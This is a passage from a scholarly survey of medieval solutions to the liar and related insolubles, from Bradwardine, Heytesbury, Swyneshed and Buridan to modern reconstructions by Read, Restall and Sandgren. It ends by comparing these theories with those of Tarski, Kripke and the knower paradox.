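Robert Eland, writing some time after 1335, presented Bradwardine's and Heytesbury's solutions as the two best and told his readers to choose one. Most later authors combined them instead. They kept Heytesbury's rules, but when the opponent asked what else an insoluble signified, they answered that it also signified its own truth. This modified Heytesbury solution became standard in the Oxford teaching manuals. One anonymous author, for example, says that if "A falsehood exists" is the only proposition in the world, it signifies both that a falsehood exists and that this same proposition is true.

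Hunter adopted Bradwardine's reply to the revenge problem: when we conclude that Socrates says a falsehood, we utter a different proposition from his, "similar in sound but not in signification". John of Holland dealt with denials much as Bradwardine had. On his account, the contradictory of Socrates' proposition signifies that either Socrates does not say a falsehood or that proposition is not true. The contradictory is true because the second disjunct is true.

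Strode applied the solution to a case in which everyone who speaks the truth will receive a penny, and nobody else will. Socrates says "Socrates will not receive a penny". If he speaks truly, he gets a penny, so what he said is false. If he speaks falsely, he gets no penny, just as he said. Strode answers that Socrates' proposition also signifies its own truth, and is false. Socrates therefore receives no penny, even though he predicted this correctly.

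None of these authors seems to have argued that the additional signification is the proposition's own truth. Strode explicitly rejected closure, so he could not use Bradwardine's proof. Without that proof, Heytesbury's reasoning shows only that an insoluble signifies something further that is not the case. The manuals therefore gave students an answer to the opponent's question, "and that it is true", but no reason to prefer it to any other falsehood, such as "and a man is an ass".

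### Gregory of Rimini and Peter of Ailly

All these theories depend on words being able to signify more than they usually do. But medieval logicians also recognised mental propositions, which spoken and written propositions express. Mental propositions signify by nature and not by convention, so they cannot acquire an unusual signification in a special scenario. If someone could *think* a liar paradox, neither Heytesbury's solution nor the manuals' version would obviously apply.

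Gregory of Rimini, who taught in Paris in the 1340s, held that only spoken and written propositions could be insolubles. His own text is lost, and modern scholars have reconstructed his theory from the treatise *Concepts and Insolubles*, which Peter of Ailly wrote in 1372. In this reconstruction, the spoken proposition "This proposition is false" expresses a conjunction of two mental propositions:

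1. The spoken proposition is false.
2. Mental proposition 1 is false.

Neither mental proposition refers to itself. Their conjunction cannot be true, because its second part denies its first, so the spoken proposition that expresses it is false. Mental proposition 1, which says that the spoken proposition is false, is therefore true, and mental proposition 2 is false. Gregory's solution is close to the manuals', since denying that the spoken proposition is false amounts to saying that it is true, but he moved both parts into thought.

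Peter kept the two mental propositions but did not join them. He held that the spoken proposition expresses each of them separately, as an ambiguous sentence does, and is true in so far as it expresses the first and false in so far as it expresses the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the only medieval theory that explains why an insoluble seems true when we look at it one way and false when we look at it another.

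However, Peter's theory is open to the argument that Bradwardine had used against people who called the liar true in one sense and false in another. Someone could say, "The mental proposition that these words express in their usual sense is not true". If that mental proposition is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then things are as it signifies. This paradox is in thought, where Peter cannot divide it between two senses because mental propositions are not ambiguous. He and Gregory would both have to say that a mental proposition can never refer to itself, even by description. They would then need a form of restriction for thought, although neither needs one for speech.

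## Swyneshed, Buridan and Paul of Venice: stricter conditions for truth, 1330s to 1400

Roger Swyneshed, an English Benedictine who wrote on insolubles at Oxford in the early 1330s, wanted a solution without hidden meanings. For him, "Socrates says a falsehood" signifies that Socrates says a falsehood, and the paradox gives no reason to think that it signifies anything else. He changed the definition of truth instead:

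- A proposition is *true* if it signifies as things are and does not falsify itself.
- A proposition is *false* if it signifies otherwise than things are, or if it falsifies itself.

A proposition falsifies itself if its own falsehood follows from it. "This is false", said of itself, does so in one step. "Every proposition is false" does so because it is a proposition. "Socrates says a falsehood" does so only when Socrates says it and nothing else. Swyneshed took the idea from Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which mentions statements that destroy themselves. He thought "falsify" sounded better in Latin, since no utterance really destroys itself. Implying its own truth does not make a proposition true. "Every proposition is true" implies its own truth, but a single false proposition is enough to make it false.

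In the standard case, Swyneshed accepts steps 1 to 6 and rejects step 7. Bradwardine had rejected the same step because he thought that part of what Socrates' proposition signifies is not the case. Swyneshed thinks that all of it is the case, but that the proposition is still false because it falsifies itself. Modern logicians call the move from p to "p is true" *capture*, and the move from "p is true" to p *release*. As Alexander Sandgren explains in *Swyneshed Revisited* (2025), Swyneshed in effect keeps release but limits capture to propositions that do not falsify themselves.

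### Three conclusions

Swyneshed drew three conclusions from his definitions, and many of his contemporaries found them ridiculous.

1. *Some false propositions signify as things are.* "This is false", said of itself, is false because it falsifies itself. But that it is false is exactly what it signifies.
2. *Some valid inferences lead from a truth to a falsehood.* In his example, the premise and the conclusion have the same wording: "The conclusion of this inference is false". As the conclusion, this sentence is about itself, so it falsifies itself and is false. The premise is a different proposition, and it is about the conclusion. It signifies as things are and does not seem to falsify itself, so it is true. The inference looks valid because the conclusion only repeats the premise.
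3. *Some contradictories are both false.* Take "This is false", said of itself, and a second proposition, "That is not false", said of the first. The first is false because it falsifies itself. The second denies that the first is false, so it signifies otherwise than things are and is false too.

Bradwardine had avoided the third conclusion by holding that the contradictory of an insoluble must deny everything the insoluble signifies. Swyneshed could not use this solution because he held that an insoluble signifies only one thing.

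Ralph Strode objected that Aristotle thought it impossible for two contradictories to be false together, and Robert Eland simply called the conclusion impossible. Read once agreed, writing in his 2010 edition of Bradwardine that no true logician would accept the conclusion, because contradictories by definition cannot both be false. In *Swyneshed, Paradox and the Rule of Contradictory Pairs*, Read (2018) calls that judgment too hasty. Aristotle defines contradictories as a pair in which one affirms of a thing what the other denies of it. Swyneshed's pair satisfies this definition, which does not mention truth or falsehood.

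Swyneshed said that contradictories could both be false, though never that they could both be true, and Aristotle himself seems to give an example. Suppose that "cloak" meant both man and horse, so that "Cloak is pale" meant that man is pale and horse is pale, and "Cloak is not pale" meant that neither is. If only one of them is pale, both statements are false. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle intended such cases as exceptions to the rule, and this one depends on a word with two meanings, which Swyneshed's does not. But it still weakens Strode's appeal to authority.

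### What does a valid inference preserve?

Sandgren wants to keep Swyneshed's treatment of the liar but rejects the second conclusion. He argues that the premise of the example falsifies itself too:

1. Suppose that the inference is valid. Then it cannot have a true premise and a false conclusion.
2. Suppose also that things are as the premise signifies. Then the conclusion is false.
3. So the premise is not true (step 1), and is therefore false.
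4. The premise thus implies its own falsehood, by way of the conclusion. It falsifies itself, and is false.

If the inference is valid, then, it leads from a falsehood to a falsehood, and if it is invalid, it is not an example of what Swyneshed claimed.

Step 1 assumes that a valid inference preserves truth, and Swyneshed had already faced an objection based on that assumption. His opponent cited Aristotle's rule that if the conclusion of a valid inference is false, so is a premise. Swyneshed answered that the rule really means that if the conclusion does not signify as things are, neither does the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he could give Sandgren the same answer. In the example, the premise and the conclusion both signify as things are. The conclusion is false only because it falsifies itself, so its falsity implies nothing about the premise.

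This reply works up to a point, but Swyneshed could not say that valid inferences *always* preserve signifying as things are, because of a paradox he discusses at the end of his treatise, "This proposition does not signify as things are". If it signifies as things are, then it does not, so it does not. But this is what it signifies, so it seems that it does.

Swyneshed holds that the proposition neither signifies as things are nor signifies otherwise than things are. He also denies that it falsifies itself, because it entails only that it does not signify as things are, and he does not count this as falsehood. By his definitions, it is therefore neither true nor false. No other medieval author is known to have accepted this result for a paradox of this kind.

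The answer fits badly with his promise to take such propositions at face value. He grants that the proposition does not signify as things are, which is all its words mean, yet he denies that things are as it signifies. He had solved the liar by distinguishing truth from signifying as things are. A paradox about signifying as things are requires another distinction, which he does not explain.

The same paradox can be the conclusion of an inference: "The conclusion of this inference does not signify as things are; therefore, the conclusion of this inference does not signify as things are". On Swyneshed's account, the premise signifies as things are and the conclusion does not. Yet the conclusion repeats the premise, which is why his first example counted as valid. John Mair, who taught in Paris in the early sixteenth century, used this inference to argue that validity cannot consist in preserving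 signification as things are.

Swyneshed does not mention the inference, but he may have seen the difficulty, because he exempted from his version of Aristotle's rule any proposition that implies that it does not signify as things are. That leaves open what makes an inference valid in the exempt cases. Read (2020), in *The Rule of Contradictory Pairs, Insolubles and Validity*, concludes that we can only speculate about Swyneshed's general account of validity. A fourteenth-century commentary refers to a treatise on inference by Swyneshed, but nobody seems to have identified a copy.

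### Buridan's two theories

John Buridan taught in the arts faculty at Paris from the 1320s until at least 1358. In his *Questions on the Sophistical Refutations*, from the 1330s, he first held that every proposition, not only an insoluble, signifies its own truth. An affirmative proposition signifies that its subject and predicate supposit for the same thing, and for Buridan this is what the proposition's truth consists in. He argued similarly for negative propositions. An insoluble therefore signifies both that it is true and that it is false, and so it is false.

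This proof assumes much less than Bradwardine's, but it fails in the case it is meant for. Marsilius of Inghen, writing in Paris probably in the 1360s, pointed out that if "This proposition is false" is false, then its subject and predicate supposit for the same thing. If that were enough for truth, the proposition would be true.

Buridan came to doubt that a proposition is true whenever things are as it signifies. His example was "No proposition is negative". God could annihilate every negative proposition, and things would then be as this one signifies. But it could never be true, because it is itself negative. It is false whenever it exists, and neither true nor false when it does not.

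The example also affected Buridan's account of validity. "Every proposition is affirmative, so no proposition is negative" is a valid inference, although its premise could be true and its conclusion never could. Because the premise of "No proposition is negative, so no ass is running" is never true, that inference can never lead from a truth to a falsehood, yet it is invalid. Buridan concluded that in a valid inference, things cannot be as the premise signifies without being as the conclusion signifies. Swyneshed had used much the same idea to defend his second conclusion.

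Buridan had two further reasons for giving up the view that every proposition signifies its own truth. The view seemed to require a special kind of entity for whole propositions to signify, and he did not believe in such entities. It also made every proposition partly about language, so that "A man is running" would be about a sentence as well as about a man.

In Buridan's final theory, set out in the *Sophismata* in the mid-1350s, a proposition "virtually implies" its own truth rather than signifying it. If the proposition exists, a second proposition follows from it, stating that the first is true. For the first to be true, things must be as both signify. Buridan had kept this option open from the start, since he wrote in the early *Questions* that each proposition signifies its own truth "or at least from each it follows that it is true". The chapter *Buridan on Paradox* (2024) likewise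 traces the final theory to a revision he had already suggested there.

Let *A* be Socrates' proposition in the standard case, "Socrates says a falsehood". The final theory deals with it as follows:

1. *A* exists, so it virtually implies a second proposition, "*A* is true".
2. If *A* were true, Socrates would be saying a falsehood. He says only *A*, so *A* would be false. Therefore *A* is not true.
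3. So "*A* is true" is false, because its subject supposits for *A* and its predicate does not.
4. *A* implies this falsehood, so *A* is false.
5. Socrates therefore does say a falsehood, and the subject and predicate of *A* do supposit for the same man. But this does not make *A* true, because the proposition that *A* implies is still false.

Buridan thus agrees with Swyneshed that the liar is false although things are as it signifies, but he gives a different reason.

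Read criticised this theory in papers of 2002 and 2006, and Gyula Klima defended Buridan in 2009. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, which Read co-wrote, calls the theory deeply problematic. One difficulty comes from Buridan's own account of validity, by which *A* implies "*A* is true" only if things cannot be as *A* signifies without *A* being true. But by step 5 things are as *A* signifies, and by step 2 *A* is not true. The implication in step 1 therefore fails, and Buridan loses his reason for calling *A* false.

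He might reply that *A* is false, and that a falsehood can imply another falsehood. But this shows only that the implication never leads from a truth to a falsehood, and Buridan had insisted that a valid inference must do more than that. Alternatively, he could count *A*'s truth as part of what *A* signifies, so that things are not as *A* signifies, but that would bring back the early theory.

Buridan treats the bridge paradox more simply. In his version, Plato guards a bridge and swears that he will let Socrates cross if the next thing Socrates says is true, and throw him in the water if it is false. Socrates says "You will throw me in the water". Bradwardine had assumed that the rule of the bridge holds, and called Socrates' words false. Buridan answers that they are true or false depending on what Plato will do. Whatever Plato does, he breaks his oath, so the oath is false and he does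 not have to keep it. Plato should have made an exception for replies like this one. *Truth and Falsity in Buridan's Bridge* (Égré 2022) shows that the argument is an ordinary proof by contradiction, in which Plato's oath is the assumption to reject.

### Albert of Saxony's inference

Albert of Saxony, who taught in Paris from about 1351 to 1362, held a view close to Buridan's early one, that every proposition signifies its own truth. He applied it to an unusually varied collection of insolubles in his *Very Useful Logic*. One is "God exists and some conjunction is false", in a world where God has annihilated all other conjunctions. If it is true, some conjunction is false, and since it is the only conjunction, it is false. If it is false, its second part must be false, since God exists, so no conjunction is false, including this one. Albert gives a similar example with a conditional, "If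 God exists, then some conditional is false", where no other conditional exists.

His most striking example concerns validity. Let *A* be the inference "God exists; therefore, this inference is invalid", and let *C* be its conclusion. Albert assumes, as his readers did, that "God exists" is necessarily true.

*If valid, then invalid:*

1. Suppose that *A* is valid. Its premise is true, so *C* is true.
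2. *C* signifies that *A* is invalid, so *A* is invalid.

*If invalid, then valid:*

3. Suppose that *A* is invalid. Then it is possible for the premise to be true and *C* false.
4. But if *A* is invalid, things are as *C* signifies, so *C* is true.
5. So the premise cannot be true while *C* is false, and *A* is valid.

Albert accepts the first half and concludes that *A* is invalid. He rejects step 4 because *C* signifies both that *A* is invalid and that *C* itself is true. *A*'s invalidity is therefore not enough to make *C* true, and the premise can be true without *C* being true.

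This blocks the contradiction, but Albert's answer does not bring out how the case differs from the liar. The liar signifies that it is false and that it is true, which cannot both hold. *C* signifies that *A* is invalid and that *C* is true, and these do not obviously conflict, since *A* is invalid so long as *C* *could* be false. Albert's theory lets him avoid saying that *C* must be true, but gives him no clear proof that *C* is false.

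Albert had reversed an older example, which both Dumbleton and Heytesbury discuss: "This inference is valid; therefore, a man is an ass". If the inference is valid and its premise is true, then a man is an ass. But the premise is that the inference is valid, so the conclusion seems to follow from the premise, which makes the inference valid. The premise is then true, and a man is an ass. The inference doesn't mention falsehood, and the same argument would prove any conclusion. Philosophers now call this a validity version of Curry's paradox. The ordinary version uses a conditional, and medieval logicians also knew it in the form "If this conditional is true, then a man is an ass". Dumbleton replied that the premise of the inference is not a proposition, because trying to work out what "this inference" refers to leads into his endless regress.

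### Paul of Venice

Other logicians tightened the conditions for truth in the second half of the century. John Wyclif, probably in the early 1360s, distinguished two senses of "true". In the weaker sense, what a proposition primarily signifies must exist. In the stronger sense, what it primarily signifies must also be independent of the proposition. If "false" is taken in the stronger sense, "This is false" is true in the weaker sense and false in the stronger. But if "false" is taken in the weaker sense, the paradox seems to return.

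Paul of Venice, an Augustinian friar who studied at Oxford from 1390 to 1393, preferred Swyneshed's solution. But his *Logica Parva*, a short textbook for beginners that he wrote after returning to Italy, gives the modified Heytesbury solution, on which an insoluble also signifies that it is true. At the end of the chapter he warns that he has partly followed other people's views "in order to enable young beginners to progress more easily".

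In the much longer *Logica Magna*, Paul rejects fifteen other solutions before defending a version of Swyneshed's. Oddly, he criticises Heytesbury for refusing to specify the additional signification of an insoluble, but does not discuss the modified solution, which specifies it. Read's *'Everything true will be false'* finds the same division in two of Paul's other works. The *Quadratura*, a collection of two hundred sophisms, uses the modified Heytesbury solution, and the *Sophismata Aurea* uses Swyneshed's.

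Paul calls what the words of a proposition ordinarily convey its "exact significate". A proposition is true if its exact significate is true and nothing prevents the proposition itself from being true. An insoluble meets the first condition and fails the second. Paul accepts all three of Swyneshed's conclusions and adds a similar one about knowledge, that a person can know that an inference is valid and know its premise without knowing its conclusion. His example is "This is unknown to you; therefore, this is unknown to you", where "this" refers to the conclusion both times. You cannot know the conclusion, as in Bradwardine's paradox about knowledge, but once you have worked out that you cannot know it, you know the premise.

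He also held that an inference is valid if the contradictory of its conclusion is incompatible with its premise. In Swyneshed's example, the premise is "The conclusion is false" and the contradictory of the conclusion is "The conclusion is not false". What these two sentences signify cannot both hold, so the inference is valid, even though it leads from a truth to a falsehood. Mair's later example is valid for the same reason. Read considers this the account of validity that Swyneshed was looking for.

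Read suspects that the account is circular, because it explains "follows" in terms of incompatibility, and two propositions are incompatible if a contradiction follows from them. The *Logica Magna* is also inconsistent. In an earlier chapter, Paul proves that a valid inference with a true premise always has a true conclusion, but his proof assumes that the contradictory of a false proposition is true, which he denies when he discusses insolubles. His definition of validity can stand, but the earlier rule needs an exception that he did not state.

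Scholars disagree about whether Paul wrote the *Logica Magna*, which contains the fullest late medieval defence of Swyneshed's solution. Even if he did not, he defended the same solution in the *Sophismata Aurea*.

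## Modern reconstructions and formal self-reference, 1970s to 2025

Spade's 1975 catalogue lists and numbers the surviving treatises, many of them anonymous, and outlines their solutions. His early reconstruction of Bradwardine's theory, published in 1981, led to a dispute with Read about the closure postulate.

### Two readings of one postulate

Bradwardine wrote that a proposition signifies everything that follows from *it*, but in his proofs he used the slightly different principle that a proposition signifies everything that follows from *what it signifies*. Spade followed the first wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took the postulate to be what he called Bradwardine's Principle: if P is a proposition whose words state that p, and q follows from p, then P signifies that q.

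On this reading, the proof fails in its second case, where Bradwardine uses φ, the unspecified remainder of what the insoluble signifies. The principle covers only what follows from the proposition's own words, and φ may not follow from them. Spade therefore credited Bradwardine with a converse principle as well: if P signifies that q, then q follows from p. This makes φ available, but it also has an unwelcome result:

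1. Suppose that p.
2. Everything P signifies follows from p (converse principle), so everything P signifies is the case.
3. So P is true (definition of truth).
4. "P is true" therefore follows from p, so P signifies that P is true (Bradwardine's Principle).

This argument applies to any proposition, so every proposition signifies its own truth. Steps 1 to 3 also amount to unrestricted capture. If P is the liar, then p is "P is false", and these steps derive P's truth from its falsehood. Since P's truth implies its falsehood, the contradiction returns. Spade admitted that the converse principle ruins the solution, and that Bradwardine never states it.

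According to the article's notes, Read replied in 2002 that Bradwardine did not hold the converse principle and thought that only insolubles signify their own truth. Read interprets the postulate as closure. On this reading, Bradwardine can use φ because the insoluble signifies it, whether or not φ follows from the words. This departs from Bradwardine's wording, but it fits his proofs and does not attribute to him an unstated principle that would refute him.

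Later, Read found that closure, too, makes every proposition signify its own truth. Let *q* be the conjunction of everything that *s* signifies. If *q* is the case, then *s* is true. Since *s* signifies *q*, closure implies that *s* also signifies its own truth. This does not bring back unrestricted capture, because the truth of *s* follows from everything *s* signifies, which may be more than its words state.

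### Read's definition of truth

Read expresses Bradwardine's definition with a quantifier over everything a proposition signifies. If Sig(*s*, p) means that *s* signifies that p, and Tr(*s*) means that *s* is true, the definition is:

Tr(*s*) ↔ ∀p (Sig(*s*, p) → p)

In words, *s* is true if and only if everything *s* signifies is the case. This gives release, the principle that if *s* is true and signifies that p, then p. Capture does not follow, because *s* may also signify something that is not the case. Capture holds only when everything *s* signifies follows from p, that is, when Spade's converse principle holds for that proposition.

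Read allows us to infer the truth of a proposition from p as long as we are ready to withdraw the conclusion. He compares this to hearing an animal bray, concluding that it is an ass, and then finding a voice recorder under its fake skin.

Now let *L* be a proposition that signifies that *L* is not true.

1. If *L* is true, then *L* is not true (definition). So *L* is not true.
2. *L* therefore signifies something that is not the case (definition).
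3. That *L* is not true *is* the case, by step 1. So *L* signifies something else, which is not the case.

These steps reach Heytesbury's conclusion without using closure, which is needed only to show that *L* signifies its own truth.

Read had argued that Bradwardine's theory has an advantage over Buridan's early theory, because Bradwardine proves that the liar signifies its own truth, while Buridan assumes it. David Miller (2011), in *Truths Ancient and Modern*, replies that Bradwardine's definition of truth already contains an assumption about signification. He objects that a genuine definition should not produce new facts about what sentences signify.

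Miller also describes an extreme case in which every sentence signifies everything and no sentence is true. This case satisfies the definition, closure and the principle that a sentence signifies what it explicitly says. He uses it to show that nobody can prove the liar true from these principles. The case also shows that nobody can prove "Snow is white" true from them, even given that snow is white. We must also assume that the sentence signifies nothing beyond the whiteness of snow and its consequences.

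The definition also affects compound sentences. Bradwardine postulated that a conjunction is true if and only if both parts are, and a disjunction if and only if at least one part is. Read derives both rules from somewhat stronger versions of closure, but he has to give up the usual rules for negation and conditionals. For example, if *L* is "*L* is not true", then both *L* and the sentence it negates, "*L* is true", are false.

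His example for conditionals comes from Jean de Celaya, who wrote around 1500. Let *C* be "If *C* is true, then you are an ass". If *C* were true, you would be an ass, so *C* is false. By the usual rule, a false conditional has a true antecedent. But the antecedent is "*C* is true", so *C* would be true.

### Restall's models

In *Modal Models for Bradwardine's Theory of Truth*, Greg Restall (2008) showed that the principles of Read's version of the theory are consistent by constructing a class of models, mathematical structures in which all the principles hold. In *Models for Liars in Bradwardine's Theory of Truth*, Restall (2008) found models in which a sentence signifies its own untruth without signifying its own truth. Bradwardine's central thesis therefore does not follow from the principles as Read had formulated them, and its proof must rely on hidden assumptions.

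Read and Miller each point to a step in Bradwardine's argument that needs an extra assumption. Read notes that closure, strictly stated, does not let Bradwardine draw a conclusion by combining two things that a proposition signifies separately. Miller discusses the assumption that the liar signifies its own untruth, φ and nothing else. If the definition of truth is a *logical* equivalence, this assumption would have to be provable, and it does not seem to be. Miller can still prove Bradwardine's verdict that the liar is not true, but he sees no way to prove Bradwardine's explanation, that the liar signifies its own truth.

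There are also models in which everything that signifies at all signifies its own truth. Restall (2018), in *Truth Tellers in Bradwardine's Theory of Truth*, notes that there are good arguments that any truth-teller, such as "This proposition is true", is false. The puzzle he sees is why "Snow is white" is not false for the same reason, if it too signifies its own truth.

One answer is that the truth of "Snow is white" depends on snow, while the truth-teller's depends on nothing outside itself. But Read's definition does not capture this difference, because it makes either sentence true only if everything it signifies is the case, including that it is true.

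### A logic based on Swyneshed

Sandgren avoids these problems by following Swyneshed, who did not think insolubles have hidden signification. Sandgren's logic, which he calls "Swynish", keeps release but allows capture only for propositions that do not falsify themselves. He uses this restriction against both the liar and Curry's paradox, which involves a proposition *C* that reads "If *C* is true, then q", where q is some falsehood.

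1. Suppose that *C* is true. Then if *C* is true, q (release). So q.
2. We have derived q from the supposition that *C* is true. So if *C* is true, then q, which is *C* itself.
3. So *C* is true (capture).
4. So q (steps 2 and 3).

Sandgren rejects step 3. The antecedent, "*C* is true", implies *C*. Because q is false, *C* implies that its antecedent is false. The antecedent therefore falsifies itself, and we cannot infer that it is true even if *C* holds.

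This leaves open whether *C* itself is true. Sandgren finds that if such conditionals are true whenever their antecedents falsify themselves, then *modus tollens*, the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", fails in some cases. He therefore prefers to call *C* false. But then step 2 fails as well. Step 1 derives q by rules that Sandgren accepts, yet the corresponding conditional is false. So he has to restrict conditional proof, the usual way of establishing a conditional, as well as capture.

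A Curry sentence with a true or unknown consequent raises another problem. The same argument, applied to "If this conditional is true, then there is an even number of stars", seems to prove a fact of astronomy by logic alone. Sandgren replies that whether the antecedent falsifies itself depends on the number of stars. We cannot use capture until we know that number, so we cannot learn anything about the stars from the argument.

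If there is a third truth value, "This sentence is not true" might not falsify itself, because it could be untrue without being false. Sandgren answers this revenge problem by counting as false any sentence that implies it has *some value other than true*, a property he calls "self-VOTification". "This sentence self-VOTifies" has the property and is false, and no contradiction follows.

The sentence "Things are not as this sentence says they are", which had troubled Swyneshed, is harder. Sandgren calls it false because it implies its own falsehood. But asking whether things are as it says leads to the same contradiction that Swyneshed faced. Restricting capture does not block this contradiction, because the argument for it does not mention truth. Sandgren also cannot easily dismiss the question, because his solution to the liar requires that a sentence can be false even though things are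 as it says.

Sandgren's logic also changes negation. We can no longer infer "not p" from the fact that p is false, since the liar and its negation are both false. Excluded middle, the law that "p or not p" always holds, fails for "Either the first half of this sentence is false or the first half of this sentence is not false". The first half falsifies itself, and the second half wrongly denies that the first is false, so the whole sentence is false. Sandgren keeps bivalence, however, because each of these sentences is either true or false.

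Sandgren also needs a new account of implication. On the standard modern account, a falsehood implies everything, including its own falsehood, so every falsehood would falsify itself. He suggests that the implication must be *relevant* in some way, but leaves the details to future work.

### Self-reference from arithmetic

Restricters hoped to remove the paradox by preventing a term from referring to the sentence that contains it. Modern logic gives strong reason to think this cannot be enough.

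In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proposed that an adequate definition of truth for a language must imply every sentence of this form:

Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

The T-schema says that T⌜A⌝ if and only if A, where A is any sentence, ⌜A⌝ is a name for it, and T means "is true". The usual example is "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". The schema combines capture (if A, then T⌜A⌝) and release (if T⌜A⌝, then A). It leads to a contradiction if the language contains its own truth predicate and a sentence equivalent to its own untruth.

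Arithmetic supplies such a sentence. The diagonal lemma, which comes from Kurt Gödel's work of 1931, states that for any formula B(x), a theory with enough arithmetic proves D ↔ B(⌜D⌝) for some sentence D. The construction is short:

1. Give every formula a number, which can serve as its name. Let d(n) be the number of the sentence that results from putting n in place of the variable in formula number n. Arithmetic can define this function.
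2. Let m be the number of the formula B(d(x)).
3. Let D be the sentence B(d(m)). D results from putting m into formula number m, so d(m) is D's own number. D is therefore equivalent to B(⌜D⌝).

If B(x) is "x is not true", the result is a sentence *U* that is equivalent to "*U* is not true". *U* contains no word like "this", and the numeral in it names a *different* formula. Miller gives a version in English. Let the "transform" of an expression of the form "b has B" be the sentence that results from putting the whole expression, in quotation marks, in place of "b". Then consider:

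"b has a false transform" has a false transform.

The subject of this sentence is the quoted expression rather than the sentence itself, but the transform of that expression is the whole sentence. The sentence therefore states that it is false.

A restricter could reply that the word "transform" still refers to the whole sentence. In arithmetic, however, banning such reference would mean denying that the function d has the value it does, or refusing to number sentences. Segrave might instead say that "true" cannot apply to *U* when it occurs in *U*, but this restricts the truth predicate and brings him closer to Tarski.

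### Does such a sentence signify its own untruth?

Bradwardine's thesis covers propositions that *signify* their own untruth, but *U* is only provably equivalent to a statement of its untruth. The explicit content of *U* is that the sentence with number d(m) is not true, and it is a fact of arithmetic that this sentence is *U* itself.

By Bradwardine's closure postulate, *U* does signify its own untruth. He held that "Socrates says a falsehood" signifies its own falsehood because Socrates happens to say nothing else. If a fact about Socrates can help determine what a proposition signifies, a theorem of arithmetic surely can too.

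The answer is less clear on a stricter view of signification. *Signification, closure and indirect speech reports* compares unrestricted closure to the implausible assumption that people know every logical consequence of what they know, and recommends a weaker principle. If *U* signifies only what a reader could grasp from its symbols, it may not signify its own untruth. But even a principle that only let us swap names for the same thing would make *U* signify its own untruth, since "d(m)" and "the number of *U*" name the same number.

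Even if *U* does not signify its own untruth, Read's definition implies that it is not true. If *U* were true, its explicit content would be the case, and *U* would not be true. So *U* is not true, which means that its explicit content is the case, and *U* must also signify something else that is not the case. Heytesbury could leave this addition unspecified because spoken words signify by convention. The source of the addition is harder to identify in a formal language, where a logician has stipulated what every symbol means.

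Formal languages also make it harder to distinguish the liar from a true statement *about* the liar. Bradwardine said that his own proposition "Socrates says a falsehood" differed from Socrates' proposition in the same words. But *U* is a pattern of symbols, not a particular utterance, so a theory that proves "*U* is not true" can use the diagonal lemma to prove *U*. As Miller points out, on Bradwardine's theory *U* is then a theorem but not true. To restore the distinction, Read would have to apply truth to sentences as used in particular contexts. Sandgren needs a similar distinction and considers using contexts to draw it, but does not commit to doing so.

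### Tarski, Kripke and the knower

Tarski avoided the contradiction by separating languages. He defined truth for one language, the object language, in a richer metalanguage. Truth for the metalanguage needs a further language, and so on without end. He did this decades before Spade's catalogue and Read's editions, and his theory resembles the medieval solutions without apparently owing anything to them. Miller brings out the resemblance by comparing what three theories imply about *U*:

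- *Tarski:* *U* is true if and only if *U* belongs to the object language and *U* is not true.
- *Buridan's early theory:* *U* is true if and only if *U* is true and *U* is not true.
- *Bradwardine, in Read's version:* *U* is true if and only if *U* is not true and φ.

In each case, *U* is not true and the additional condition fails. But Tarski can check his condition from the sentence's grammar alone, whereas Bradwardine learns that φ fails only by working through the paradox.

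The theories differ over the loop in which *a* is "*b* is true" and *b* is "*a* is false". Miller finds that on Read's definition *a* is not true, but the truth value of *b* remains open. On Tarski's theory, neither sentence is true, because both lie outside the object language.

Saul Kripke proposed in 1975 that a language can contain its own truth predicate if some sentences have no truth value. He assigned values in stages, so that once "Snow is white" is true, "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true at the next stage, and so on. The liar never receives a value, so it is neither true nor false. But "The liar is not true" has no value either, so Kripke needs a richer language to say that the liar is not true.

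Kripke also observed that an ordinary remark about truth can become paradoxical if the facts are unfavorable. Medieval logicians had made the same point with their scenarios.

| Approach | The liar | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradwardine, in Read's version | False | Unrestricted capture and the usual truth rules for negation and conditionals |
| Swyneshed, in Sandgren's version | False | Unrestricted capture, excluded middle and the usual rules for negation and conditionals |
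| Tarski | Outside the object language | A single truth predicate for all languages |
| Kripke | Neither true nor false | Bivalence and the ability to state the verdict in the same language |

Bradwardine's "You do not know this proposition" also has a modern parallel, the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague introduced in 1960. In one version, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence *D* equivalent to "*D* is not known". The argument assumes that whatever is known is the case, and that whatever we have proved is known.

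1. Suppose that *D* is known. Then *D* is the case, so *D* is not known. Therefore *D* is not known.
2. This is equivalent to *D*, so we have proved *D*.
3. So *D* is known, which contradicts step 1.

Bradwardine would say that *D* is false and that we have proved a different proposition in similar words. The formal version does not allow this reply, because step 2 proves *D* itself. He could reject step 3 instead. On his theory, *U* is a theorem but not true, so a proof does not guarantee truth and therefore cannot guarantee knowledge. But he would then have to explain why we should trust other proofs, including his own proof that the liar is false.
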